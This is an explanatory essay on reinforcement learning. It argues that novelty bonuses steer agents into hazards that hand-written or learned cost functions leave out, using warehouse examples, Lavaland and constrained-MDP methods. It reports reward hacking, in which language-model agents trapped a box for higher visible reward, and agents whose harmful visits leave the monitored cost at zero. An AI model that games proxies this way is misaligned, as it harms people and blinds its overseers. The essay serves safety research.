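# Why novelty-seeking agents explore where safety costs are incompletely specified

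## How novelty bonuses and safety costs work

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that score. For example, an agent might drive a robot around a warehouse to find packages. Because packages are few and the building is large, its designers add a small bonus whenever the robot reaches a new place. They also penalise it for the dangers they listed in advance: hitting a shelf, hitting a person, and driving too fast. They did not think to list the goods-lift shaft at the far end of the building, whose gate sometimes stands open. The first time the robot drives through that gate, it receives the bonus for a new place without any penalty.

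In reinforcement learning, the state, s, is the situation at a given moment, such as a robot's position and what lies around it. An action, a, is a move the agent can make in that state, and a policy, π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. The agent receives a reward after each action, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, or episode. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ below 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, which makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

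That search goes badly when reward is sparse, meaning zero for almost every state and action. An agent that has never found a reward has nothing to learn from, and finding one by acting at random can take a very long time. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of keys and locked rooms, an agent that moves at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Designers could write a denser reward by hand, but this is often impractical to do for every task, and it can teach the agent the wrong behavior. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets an extra reward for contact with the ball and might learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win.

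### Paying for novelty

A novelty bonus is an extra reward that requires no knowledge of the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) defines the agent's total reward as the task reward plus η times the bonus, where η sets the weight of the bonus and may shrink during training. Researchers also speak of curiosity, which here means only this added term.

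The simplest novelty bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. After n(s) visits to state s, the bonus is β/√n(s), where β is a constant the designer picks. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four, and 0.1 after 100. Some researchers have used 1/n(s) instead, which drops faster, to 0.25 after four visits and 0.01 after 100.

The square root comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far an average of n samples is likely to stray from the true mean. If the agent estimates an action's worth by averaging the rewards it has received for it, the inequality gives a margin of error proportional to 1/√n. Adding this margin to the estimate produces an optimistic value, roughly the best the action could be given the evidence so far. An agent that always takes the action with the highest optimistic value will try actions it knows little about.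 It either finds them good or keeps trying them until the margin shrinks and another action looks better. The inequality is two-sided, so the true value may lie as far below the estimate as above it, but the agent uses only the upper end of that range.

Caron and colleagues trace this form of bonus in full decision problems to work by Strehl and Littman in 2008. The bonus depends on N(s,a), the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, so an untried action in a familiar state still earns a bonus. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds the condition that β must be sufficiently large. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a version in which the bonus is part of the equation the agent uses to compute each action's long-run value, so distant novelty also affects that value. With γ = 0.9, a bonus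 of 1 five steps away adds about 0.59 to the value of setting off towards it, and the agent will plan a route there through familiar states.

### Random network distillation

Counting stops being useful when states are very detailed. Two camera images of the same aisle differ in thousands of pixels, so almost every image would have a count of zero or one, and they would all look equally new. Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation, which replaces the count with a prediction error.

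The designer sets the weights of a neural network at random and then freezes them. This target network turns any observation x into a vector of numbers, f(x), which is arbitrary but always the same for the same observation. The designer trains a second network, the predictor, on the observations the agent collects, adjusting its weights to reduce the squared distance ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² between its output, f̂(x), and the target's. Each time the agent receives an observation, the bonus is this squared distance. It is small for observations similar to those in the predictor's training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. Each new observation then joins the training data, so the bonus for visiting a place shrinks as the agent returns to it.

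Burda and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on fixed-size sets that mixed zeros with one other digit, varied the share of that other digit, and measured the error on new images of it. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, as a substitute for a visit count should. The test also bears on the objection that a powerful enough training method might find a predictor that copies the target on every input, visited or not, which would make the bonus vanish everywhere. Ordinary gradient training did not do this on the digits. One small image set is fairly weak evidence for the general claim, though the method's later success in games adds support.

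The arbitrary target avoids a weakness of earlier schemes, in which the network had to predict the next observation. Such a network can never learn to predict the static on a television, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors may stay in front of the screen. A random but frozen network gives a fixed output for each observation, so randomness in what happens next no longer inflates the error. More broadly, Caron and colleagues want the bonus to fade because a persistent one can bias the final policy away from the task.

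In a less prominent design choice that matters for safety, Burda and colleagues treat the game's score and novelty differently when the character dies. The return from the score stops at death, but the return from novelty includes later episodes. They reason that an agent whose future novelty dropped to zero at every death would become too risk-averse to attempt a tricky manoeuvre towards a possible secret room. In terms of novelty, dying therefore only sets the agent back by the time it takes to replay familiar ground. With this design, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The design suits a game that can restart without damage, but not a robot that could wreck itself by falling down a lift shaft.

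### Costs and budgets

Visit counts and prediction errors depend on what the agent has already encountered. Information about danger has to come from elsewhere. In much of the research on safe reinforcement learning, it comes from a cost function, c(s,a), which is zero if taking action a in state s is harmless and positive if it is harmful.

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, attribute to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.) Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then to

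maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget. Designers who worry about several kinds of harm can give each its own cost function and budget. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard formalism for research on safe exploration and released a set of simulated control tasks, Safety Gym, for measuring progress.

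The budget limits the average cost, so a policy can meet it even if some episodes go far over. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study tasks of up to 1,000 steps with a budget of d = 25. They imagine a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100, four times the budget, in the other ten. Its mean cost is only 10. Stricter formulations cap the cost at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque in a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. Both formulations still use c to measure harm.

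Many algorithms fold the constraint into the reward and train the agent on

reward − λ · cost,

where λ acts as a price per unit of cost. The algorithm adjusts the price as it goes, adding α(J_C − d) to λ at each update, with α a small step size, and never letting λ fall below zero. Suppose λ is 0.5, α is 0.01 and the budget is 25. If recent episodes average a cost of 45, λ rises to 0.7. If they average 15, it falls to 0.4, because the agent has budget to spare. Some designers skip the adjustment and fix the penalty by hand. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025), which reviews such penalties in the planning of bridge repairs, calls them easy to implement but warns that a badly tuned one leaves a policy that still breaks the limit. The adjustable price is no guarantee either when the policy is a neural network,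 as Tetteh and Fleming point out.

An agent with both additions therefore maximises

task reward + η · novelty bonus − λ · cost.

Caron and colleagues observe that the novelty bonus can be read as a constraint, where the agent collects as much task reward as possible while gathering at least a set amount of novelty. Under this reading, the agent has both a minimum for novelty and a maximum for safety cost.

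### Where the cost function comes from

In benchmarks, engineers write the cost c by hand, and it is usually short. The tasks in *SB-TRPO* (2025) come from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark suite that assigns costs for touching hazards, displacing them, leaving safe regions and breaking a speed limit. In the driving task of *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), the cost is 1 if another car is within a distance of 0.2, in the simulator's units, and 0 otherwise. In the same paper's robot arm task, the cost is 1 when the arm's tip enters one particular sphere.

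Real requirements are rarely so easy to write down. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, give the example of uncomfortable or risky manoeuvres in autonomous driving, which are hard to quantify and partly a matter of human preference. The alternative is to learn the cost from data. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes work that infers constraints from demonstrations and work that fits them to people's preferences between alternatives.

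Li and colleagues learn the cost function, ĉ(s,a), from human judgements. People compare two recorded runs and say which they prefer. Under the standard model, they choose run 1 with probability σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁), where Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂ are the learned total costs of the runs and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the learned costs are 1 and 3, the predicted probability of choosing run 1 is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts ĉ until such predictions match people's answers.

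A cost function can rank runs correctly and still get the amounts wrong. Li and colleagues argue that the standard model tends to produce a symmetrical spread of costs, while real costs often have a long tail of very bad runs. This is because a robot that has just hit something is more likely to get into further trouble. The learned average is then too low, so a policy can pass the budget test while actually exceeding the budget. To address this, they push the learned cost of runs labelled unsafe further above the threshold.

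### True cost and specified cost

The problem that Li and colleagues found is one example of a wider gap between true and specified costs. The true cost of a state or action is the harm it does by the designer's standards. The specified cost is the cost signal the agent receives, whether an engineer wrote it or a network learned it. The budget test and the penalty weight λ respond only to the specified cost, so λ falls while that cost stays under budget, even if the true cost is rising.

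*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments. Each has a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want, including safety. In one environment, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses a point for every step. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a longer route leaves the box movable. The performance function deducts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner.

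In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language-model agents attempting this puzzle scored an average of 32.3 by the visible reward and 22.8 by the hidden one. The difference of 9.5 is close to the full corner penalty, which suggests that the agents trapped the box in nearly every run. They needed no novelty bonus to do this because the harmful route was shorter. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) extends the setup to text versions of office work such as a database migration, again without telling the agent what makes an action dangerous.

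In a test environment, experimenters can subtract one score from the other because they wrote both. Elsewhere, as Leike and colleagues note, the true standard exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and nobody can look up its value for a given state. A blind spot is a region where the specified cost is well below the true cost. In the warehouse, the lift shaft is an unlisted hazard, unlike the shelves. The thesis to be tested is that a novelty bonus makes an agent reach unlisted hazards more often, because the specified cost often covers unvisited states badly.

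## How a cost function comes to miss hazards

For any state s, the shortfall in the cost function is the gap

g(s) = true cost of s − specified cost of s.

If driving into the lift shaft does 100 units of harm and the cost function assigns it a cost of 0, the gap g at the shaft is 100. At a shelf where the harm and the assigned cost are both 5, the gap is zero. If the function assigns a cost of 3 to crossing a harmless strip of floor tape, the gap is −3, and the robot makes needless detours. A blind spot is a region where g is large and positive. If costs depend on the action as well as the state, the gap does too.

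*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a similar quantity for rewards, the proxy reward (the imperfect one the agent trains on) minus the true reward. It scores a policy by the average absolute size of this difference over the states and actions the policy visits. Errors in places the agent never goes are left out, which is sensible because they do no harm. But using the absolute size treats a needless penalty as being as bad as a missing one. For safety the sign matters, because a danger is hidden only where the proxy reward is higher than the true reward.

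A cost function can miss a hazard for at least three reasons. The designer may leave it out, the agent's features may be unable to represent it, or a learned cost function may extrapolate badly beyond its training data.

### Hazards left off the list

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase of water if one is in its path. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. They write that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the others.

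This indifference follows from how designers write cost functions. A hand-written function is usually a sum of penalties, such as 5 for hitting a shelf plus 50 for hitting a person. A hazard missing from the sum adds zero, the same as a hazard the designer examined and judged harmless, so the agent cannot tell the two cases apart from the signal. Raising the penalty weight λ does not help, because any multiple of zero is zero. If breaking the vase saves the robot one second, and its objective rewards saving time at all, breaking the vase raises its score.

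*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes.

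Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no value can fall below zero, a system that maximises the sum of the two included attributes raises each of them to about 7.1 and drops the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state is not necessarily bad. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily worse off, one of which is that the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

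This proof relies heavily on competition for resources. A vase in the robot's path fits the model fairly well, since avoiding it takes time. The lift shaft does not, because falling into it delivers no packages, and a robot rewarded only for packages might never go near it. Leaving the shaft off the list removes the deterrent, but the robot still needs a reason to go there, such as a novelty bonus.

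### Hazards the agent cannot perceive

A designer may know about a hazard and still be unable to penalize it in the cost function. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car represents a road the same way whether or not an ambulance is on it, so it will confidently keep driving when it should pull over. Further training in the simulator will not change that.

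Any cost function that depends only on those features has the same defect. Suppose that driving on does 50 units of harm when an ambulance is near and none otherwise, and that an ambulance is near one time in 100. The function must assign both situations the same value. Even if that value is the correct average, 0.5, it understates the harm by 49.5 units when an ambulance is near.

Feedback from people also becomes harder to interpret. A single "unacceptable" mark shows that at least one real situation the car perceives as that state is dangerous, but no number of "acceptable" marks can show that all of them are safe. In the example above, an observer who checks 50 random cases has about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing an ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a classifier on such marks to predict which perceived states may hide a danger, so that the agent can ask for help there.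 The method assumes that the missing feature correlates with features the agent can see, as being an ambulance might correlate with a vehicle's size or colour.

Their definition of a blind spot, unlike the one based on g, depends on what the agent has learned to do. They count a perceived state as a blind spot if the agent's learned action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent. If the agent learned to pull over everywhere, the blind spot would disappear, but the cost function would still have a gap.

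### Learned costs far from their data

In an unfamiliar state, a cost function learned from data extrapolates from its training rather than defaulting to zero, and its estimate can be too low or too high. For example, a network that has learned to assign higher costs near shelves might assign no cost to the lift shaft, which is far from any shelf, and a high cost to a harmless stack of cardboard.

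Data are often scarcest for the most dangerous behaviour, because collecting examples of harm means causing some. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to learn constraints from safe expert demonstrations alone. They first use the demonstrations to learn a model of how the system moves, then use the model to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's. The expert probably passed up the extra reward because a constraint forbade that behaviour, so the method treats it as a violation. In simulated control tasks, the method recovered constraints better than existing methods that also learn from fixed data.

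These invented violations lie close to the demonstrations, where the learned model of motion is most reliable. They also depend on the forbidden behaviour earning more reward. If crossing the lift shaft is no quicker, the expert's avoidance of it doesn't show that it is forbidden, and the learned function may miss the hazard. *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar limit. Its learned cost function still worked with a longer planning horizon, new starting positions and moved gates, but the paper concludes that it applies only to unseen scenarios close to the training setting.

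### Lavaland

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) asked what an agent could do about a hazard that its designer forgot. In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass, and tests it on maps that contain only those kinds of terrain. The robot then meets lava, for which the reward function contains no deliberate penalty, just as an incomplete cost function has no term for some hazards.

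The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid on which the robot moves in four directions. The training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps are 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. In the easier conditions, the robot has a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. The reward is a weighted sum of features. Since the training maps contain no lava, the lava feature's weight does not affect the robot's behaviour on them.

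In the harder conditions, the robot has no feature that identifies lava. It observes each square as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. Alice's intended rewards are +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she collects 1,000 examples of these three terrains and fits a linear function that predicts the reward from the raw numbers. In another, she trains a classifier to label each square as one of the three and assigns a reward to each label. Both methods give lava an arbitrary reward, and the classifier may label it as the target.

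The proposed remedy is to treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. Let w be a candidate for her true weights. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals, such as the number of dirt squares crossed, that the robot collects on the training map when it follows her written reward. The model assumes that

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(κ · w·φ̃),

where κ expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. In words, she is likely to write a reward function that leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, on the maps she had in mind. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate w.

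The robot crosses no lava in training, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero and the lava weight is multiplied by zero. A weight of −10 therefore explains Alice's choice as well as a weight of +10. The robot learns nothing about the lava weight from her reward function, but it becomes more certain about the weights for dirt and grass, which did affect its behaviour in training.

This uncertainty does not change the robot's choice of route if it maximises expected reward. Suppose that a short route across one lava square earns 0.9 plus the lava weight, that a detour earns 0.6, and that the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −1, 0 and +1. The average weight is zero, so the short route has the higher expected reward, 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible weights and choose the route with the best worst case. The short route's worst case is −0.1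 and the detour's is 0.6, so the robot takes the detour.

In the experiments, taking the worst case separately at each step was much more robust than taking it once for the whole route, which works only if a single sample contains a bad value for every kind of terrain. The results also depended on the reference point against which the planner compares rewards. The best choice was the average of the features seen in training, which steers the robot towards routes like those in training.

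The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square. With terrain features available, a robot using the new method entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. The pattern was similar with raw observations, even though nobody had built a lava feature. Every method did worse when a classifier labeled the observations first. The classifier mistook some lava for the target, and the robot then had to reason about Alice's intentions from the labels, without the raw numbers that distinguished lava.

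These are small grids with simple reward functions, and the method works only if the set of candidates includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this by having the agent ask which of several reward functions leads to the best behaviour, and by adding new features with each batch of maps. While the agent was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's routes had almost half the variance in reward of a planner that ignored risk, but they earned much less. Liampas warns of "blindness to success", in which the agent stays in safe squares and ignores its goal. The agent's questions were answered by a program that had access to the true reward, which is easier than asking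 a person.

### Estimates that run low

Even if the cost function assigns the correct cost to every state, the agent can underestimate the danger. To plan ahead, it needs an estimate of the total future cost of taking action a in state s, written Q_C(s,a). Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that these estimates tend to be too low, and that this is a major reason agents exceed their cost budgets during training.

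The bias comes from choosing the smallest of several noisy numbers. When an agent is over budget, its updates favour actions with low estimated cost. Suppose that each estimate equals the correct value plus an error ε that averages zero. Then

E[min over a of (Q_C(s,a) + ε_a)] ≤ min over a of Q_C(s,a).

For example, suppose two actions both have a correct value of 10, and their estimates have independent errors that are equally likely to be +2 or −2. The smaller estimate is 12 only if both errors are positive, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 8, so its average is 9. With four such actions, the average falls to 8.25. The agent uses the low estimate to update its estimates for earlier states, so the error spreads backwards through the task.

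Gao and colleagues tested for this bias in two standard algorithms, one that limits the size of each policy update and one that adjusts a penalty on cost. They ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the discounted costs it incurred, and compared that average with the algorithm's estimate. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low in several environments. The costs in these episodes came from the simulator's cost function, so the test measures errors in forecasting the specified cost. A hazard missing from that function would not appear in either the average or the estimate.

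Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already used 100 episodes to check an algorithm that learns partly from data collected by its earlier policies, and found that it severely underestimated cost. They explain that errors in cost matter more than errors in reward because the agent has to compare cost with a fixed budget, whereas it can choose well with inaccurate reward estimates as long as they rank the actions correctly. If the budget is 25 and the actual total cost is 27 but the estimate is 24, the algorithm lowers the cost penalty λ when it should raise it.

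To correct this, they train several cost networks and use the average of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If three networks estimate 20, 24 and 28, the average is 24, just under the budget. Adding two standard deviations gives about 30.5, which is over the budget, so the agent becomes more careful. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses a similar upper estimate for agents that learn only from recorded data. With this higher estimate, the agent also rejects some policies that would have met the budget. Comparing the networks doesn't reveal every mistake, because they all train on the same cost values and may all make the same error.

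The method that Gao and colleagues propose, called MICE, adds an extra cost near places where the agent has already incurred one. It stores states with a positive cost in a memory, which it refreshes with samples from the latest policy. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar entries and computes

extra cost = √(sum of K), where K = 0.001 / (l² + 0.001)

and l is the distance to a stored state. A state that exactly matches all ten entries receives about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each, the extra cost is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is about 0.1. (The method then rescales these values.) A weight on the extra cost rises when the agent's estimates are too low and falls when they are too high. The formula borrows from a way of counting visits for novelty bonuses, but here resemblance to past experience brings a charge.

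They tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using a cost budget of 25 and six random seeds. The error in the cost estimates moved close to zero. Budget violations fell significantly, and the agents earned about as much reward as those trained with competing methods. On the running tasks, MICE stayed within the budget throughout training. A simpler correction, using the higher of two cost estimates, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

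The improvement seems to depend on where the extra cost falls rather than on general caution. When the researchers replaced the memory-based cost with a fixed one, the agents performed worse, and a fixed cost of 5 led to more violations than a fixed cost of 3.

The memory can contain only states that the agent has visited and to which the cost function assigned a positive cost. It has no entry for a hazard the agent has never met. A hazard missing from the cost function never enters the memory, however often the agent encounters it, because the recorded cost is always zero. MICE therefore improves forecasts of the specified cost and leaves g unchanged. The method in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) has a similar limit. It adjusts how boldly an agent explores according to estimated cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge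 that this does not effectively control the cost of exploration when too little data makes the estimates unreliable, especially early in training.

### Testing the definition on hard cases

Suppose the warehouse's cost function assigns a cost of 5 to hitting a forklift, while the true cost is 100. The function includes the hazard but understates its cost by 95, so this is a blind spot. With λ = 1, the robot will hit a forklift for any reward above 5. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification by Pan and colleagues in which this error would count as misweighting. Raising λ to 20 would correct the penalty for hitting a forklift, though it would have no effect if the assigned cost were zero. It would also raise the penalty for hitting a shelf from 5 to 100, and the robot might stop entering narrow aisles.

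A cost function can be correct about a hazard the robot has never visited. If it assigns a cost of 80 to entering a chemical store, and entering does 80 units of harm, the gap is zero and the store is not a blind spot. The robot may still drive in, because an agent that learns costs from experience has no information about this one until it enters. A map of the listed hazards, supplied in advance, could prevent that harm, but it would not show the lift shaft, which the function does not list. If the cost function is itself learned, with no examples from the chemical store, the cost it assigns there may be wrong, and the store may be a blind spot too.

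An unfamiliar but harmless place, such as a freshly painted room, has a true cost of zero, so the gap is zero if the cost function also assigns it zero. The cautious robot from Lavaland would still avoid the room. A learned cost function might assign it a positive cost, which would make the gap negative. Familiar places can also have large gaps. A robot that drives the same aisle every day may slowly wear away the painted line that keeps people out of its path, while its cost function assigns zero cost throughout. Unfamiliarity and a large gap are therefore separate properties, and the claim that they tend to occur together needs its own argument.

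## Why a novelty bonus leads agents to hazards the cost function misses

The argument that a novelty bonus leads agents into blind spots has five premises:

1. The bonus is highest where the agent has been least.
2. A cost function is most accurate where its designers, or the data behind it, have been.
3. The places the agent knows least are largely the places the cost function covers worst, so the bonus and the gap g rise together.
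4. Where the cost function is wrong, it tends to be too low.
5. The agent can reach these places, and the bonus outweighs its other incentives.

If all five premises hold, an agent with a novelty bonus enters hazards missing from the cost function more often than an agent without one, and its recorded cost does not include the harm. Each premise describes a tendency and has exceptions.

### Four zones in a warehouse

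Suppose the warehouse has four zones, and the robot always goes to the zone with the highest score, where

score = task reward − 5 · specified cost + 1/√n

and n is the number of times it has been there.

| Zone | What is there | n | Task reward | Specified cost | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar aisle | 100 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | Listed hazard | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
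| C | Unlisted hazard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | Harmless and unlisted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C and D tie for the highest score, so the robot visits them first. Each visit to one of them lowers that zone's score, from 1 to 0.71, then to 0.58, 0.50, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.38. If A's score stays at 0.4, the robot visits C and D six times each before A has the highest score. It never enters B. Six of its 12 visits do harm, but its recorded cost is zero.

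Without the bonus, A scores 0.3, C and D score 0, and B scores −5. The robot stays in A and does no harm.

For comparison, a robot that picks zones uniformly at random enters each zone three times on average in 12 visits. Its three visits to B and three to C make six harmful visits, the same total as with the bonus. But the cost function penalizes the three visits to B, so anyone monitoring the recorded cost can see that something is wrong. With the bonus, the recorded cost gives no such warning.

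The equal totals depend on one of the two unlisted zones being hazardous. The next table varies that number.

| Hazards among C and D | Harmful visits with the bonus (recorded) | Harmful visits at random (recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (0) | 3 (3) |
| One | 6 (0) | 6 (3) |
| Both | 12 (0) | 9 (3) |

The bonus gives the robot no reason to prefer C to D. It raises the score of every unfamiliar zone, and the penalty then rules out the listed hazards, so the robot explores unfamiliar zones that carry no penalty. Whether those zones are dangerous depends on the warehouse. If fewer than half of them are, this robot does less harm than one that chooses zones at random.

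A good list of hazards still helps, even if it is incomplete. For example, if a building has 100 unfamiliar places, ten of them dangerous, and the cost function lists eight of the ten, the robot avoids those eight. It explores the other 92, only two of which are dangerous. But all its harmful visits are to those two places, and those visits add nothing to the recorded cost.

### The bonus is highest where the agent has been least

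This premise is true by definition if the bonus is based on a visit count, but if it is based on prediction error, the premise is true only when unfamiliarity is the main cause of the error. Burda and colleagues list three other causes: randomness in what the network has to predict, a network that lacks the information or capacity to predict it, and training that fails to find the best predictor. They designed random network distillation to remove the first two.

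The best-known objection, called the noisy-TV problem, is that random events, like the television static mentioned earlier, can keep earning a bonus. Suppose the bonus is the surprise of the next observation, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave it. If each button press switches a television to one of eight equally likely channels, an agent that has learned the odds perfectly still earns log₂ 8 = 3 bits per press, while its bonus for a new corridor shrinks with every visit.

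In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built the thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The only task reward was in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it, while agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

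Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe the problem as still open. In one test, an agent drove a simulated car in a valley and could also flip a switch that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible states into 100 bins and measured coverage as the percentage the agent visited. With random network distillation, the switch cut coverage from 45.5 to 28.0 per cent. With a curiosity method designed to ignore anything the agent cannot control, coverage fell from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent, perhaps because the agent did control this switch. Hou and colleagues' own bonus rewards improvement in the agent's predictions instead of error. An agent cannot get better at predicting random numbers, so it gets almost no bonus from them, and coverage fell only from 76.5 to 67.0 per cent.

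Counting state visits avoids the noisy-TV trap in small grid worlds, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), but larger environments need substitutes such as prediction errors, and these are imperfect even without noise. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that standard random network distillation can spread its bonus unevenly over states at the start of training. After many updates, the bonus may no longer distinguish frequently visited states from rarely visited ones.

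These results weaken the link between the bonus and unfamiliarity. An agent stuck at a television will not reach the lift shaft, so noise may keep it safe by accident. But researchers treat the attraction to noise as a defect, and each method that reduces it makes the bonus a better measure of unfamiliarity. The premise therefore holds best for the most successful exploration methods.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) raise a different problem, that unfamiliar observations may not be informative. They describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off the machine's display. Play mode keeps the display showing random digits and colours but gives no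 answer about the alarm. The agent already knows the odds behind the display, so it learns nothing from watching it.

Inspection is the more informative choice. An agent that inspects can reproduce the display's behaviour by tossing coins, but an agent that plays cannot recover the missing answer, because the alarm could still ring after any finite period of silence. Yet Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises their count-based bonus over 64 or more steps plays, since the display produces a wider variety of observations. The result is the same for maximising prediction error or empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions influence what it observes next.

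A reward for information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, does better. If the agent discounts later rewards, this reward leads it to inspect. If it adds up rewards forever without discounting, inspecting and playing tie, because an agent that plays also becomes almost certain on average after a long silence. Viteri and colleagues prove that when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a positive probability, any improvement in exploration, by their definition, raises the undiscounted total.

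The premise still holds despite this result, since the count-based bonus still rewards rare observations. But the result weakens a possible defence of novelty bonuses, that an agent that runs into hazards at least learns where they are. The warehouse robot might prefer a flickering control panel to a sensor that reports whether the gate to the lift shaft is open. Viteri and colleagues analyse perfect maximisers in small invented environments, so their proofs show what these bonuses reward but not how trained agents behave.

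### Cost functions are most accurate where people or data have been

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) give a clear example of this premise in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their agent moves around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training it starts in the lower left corner, and a simulated user labels its moves as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from these labels.

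The two baseline methods collected labelled moves by acting in the training environment, either at random or by following the current reward model. The agents rarely reached the trap, and the resulting models identified no unsafe states. One of them rewarded moving up and to the right, past the goal and towards the trap. When the researchers started the agent in the upper right corner instead, it failed 75 per cent of the time.

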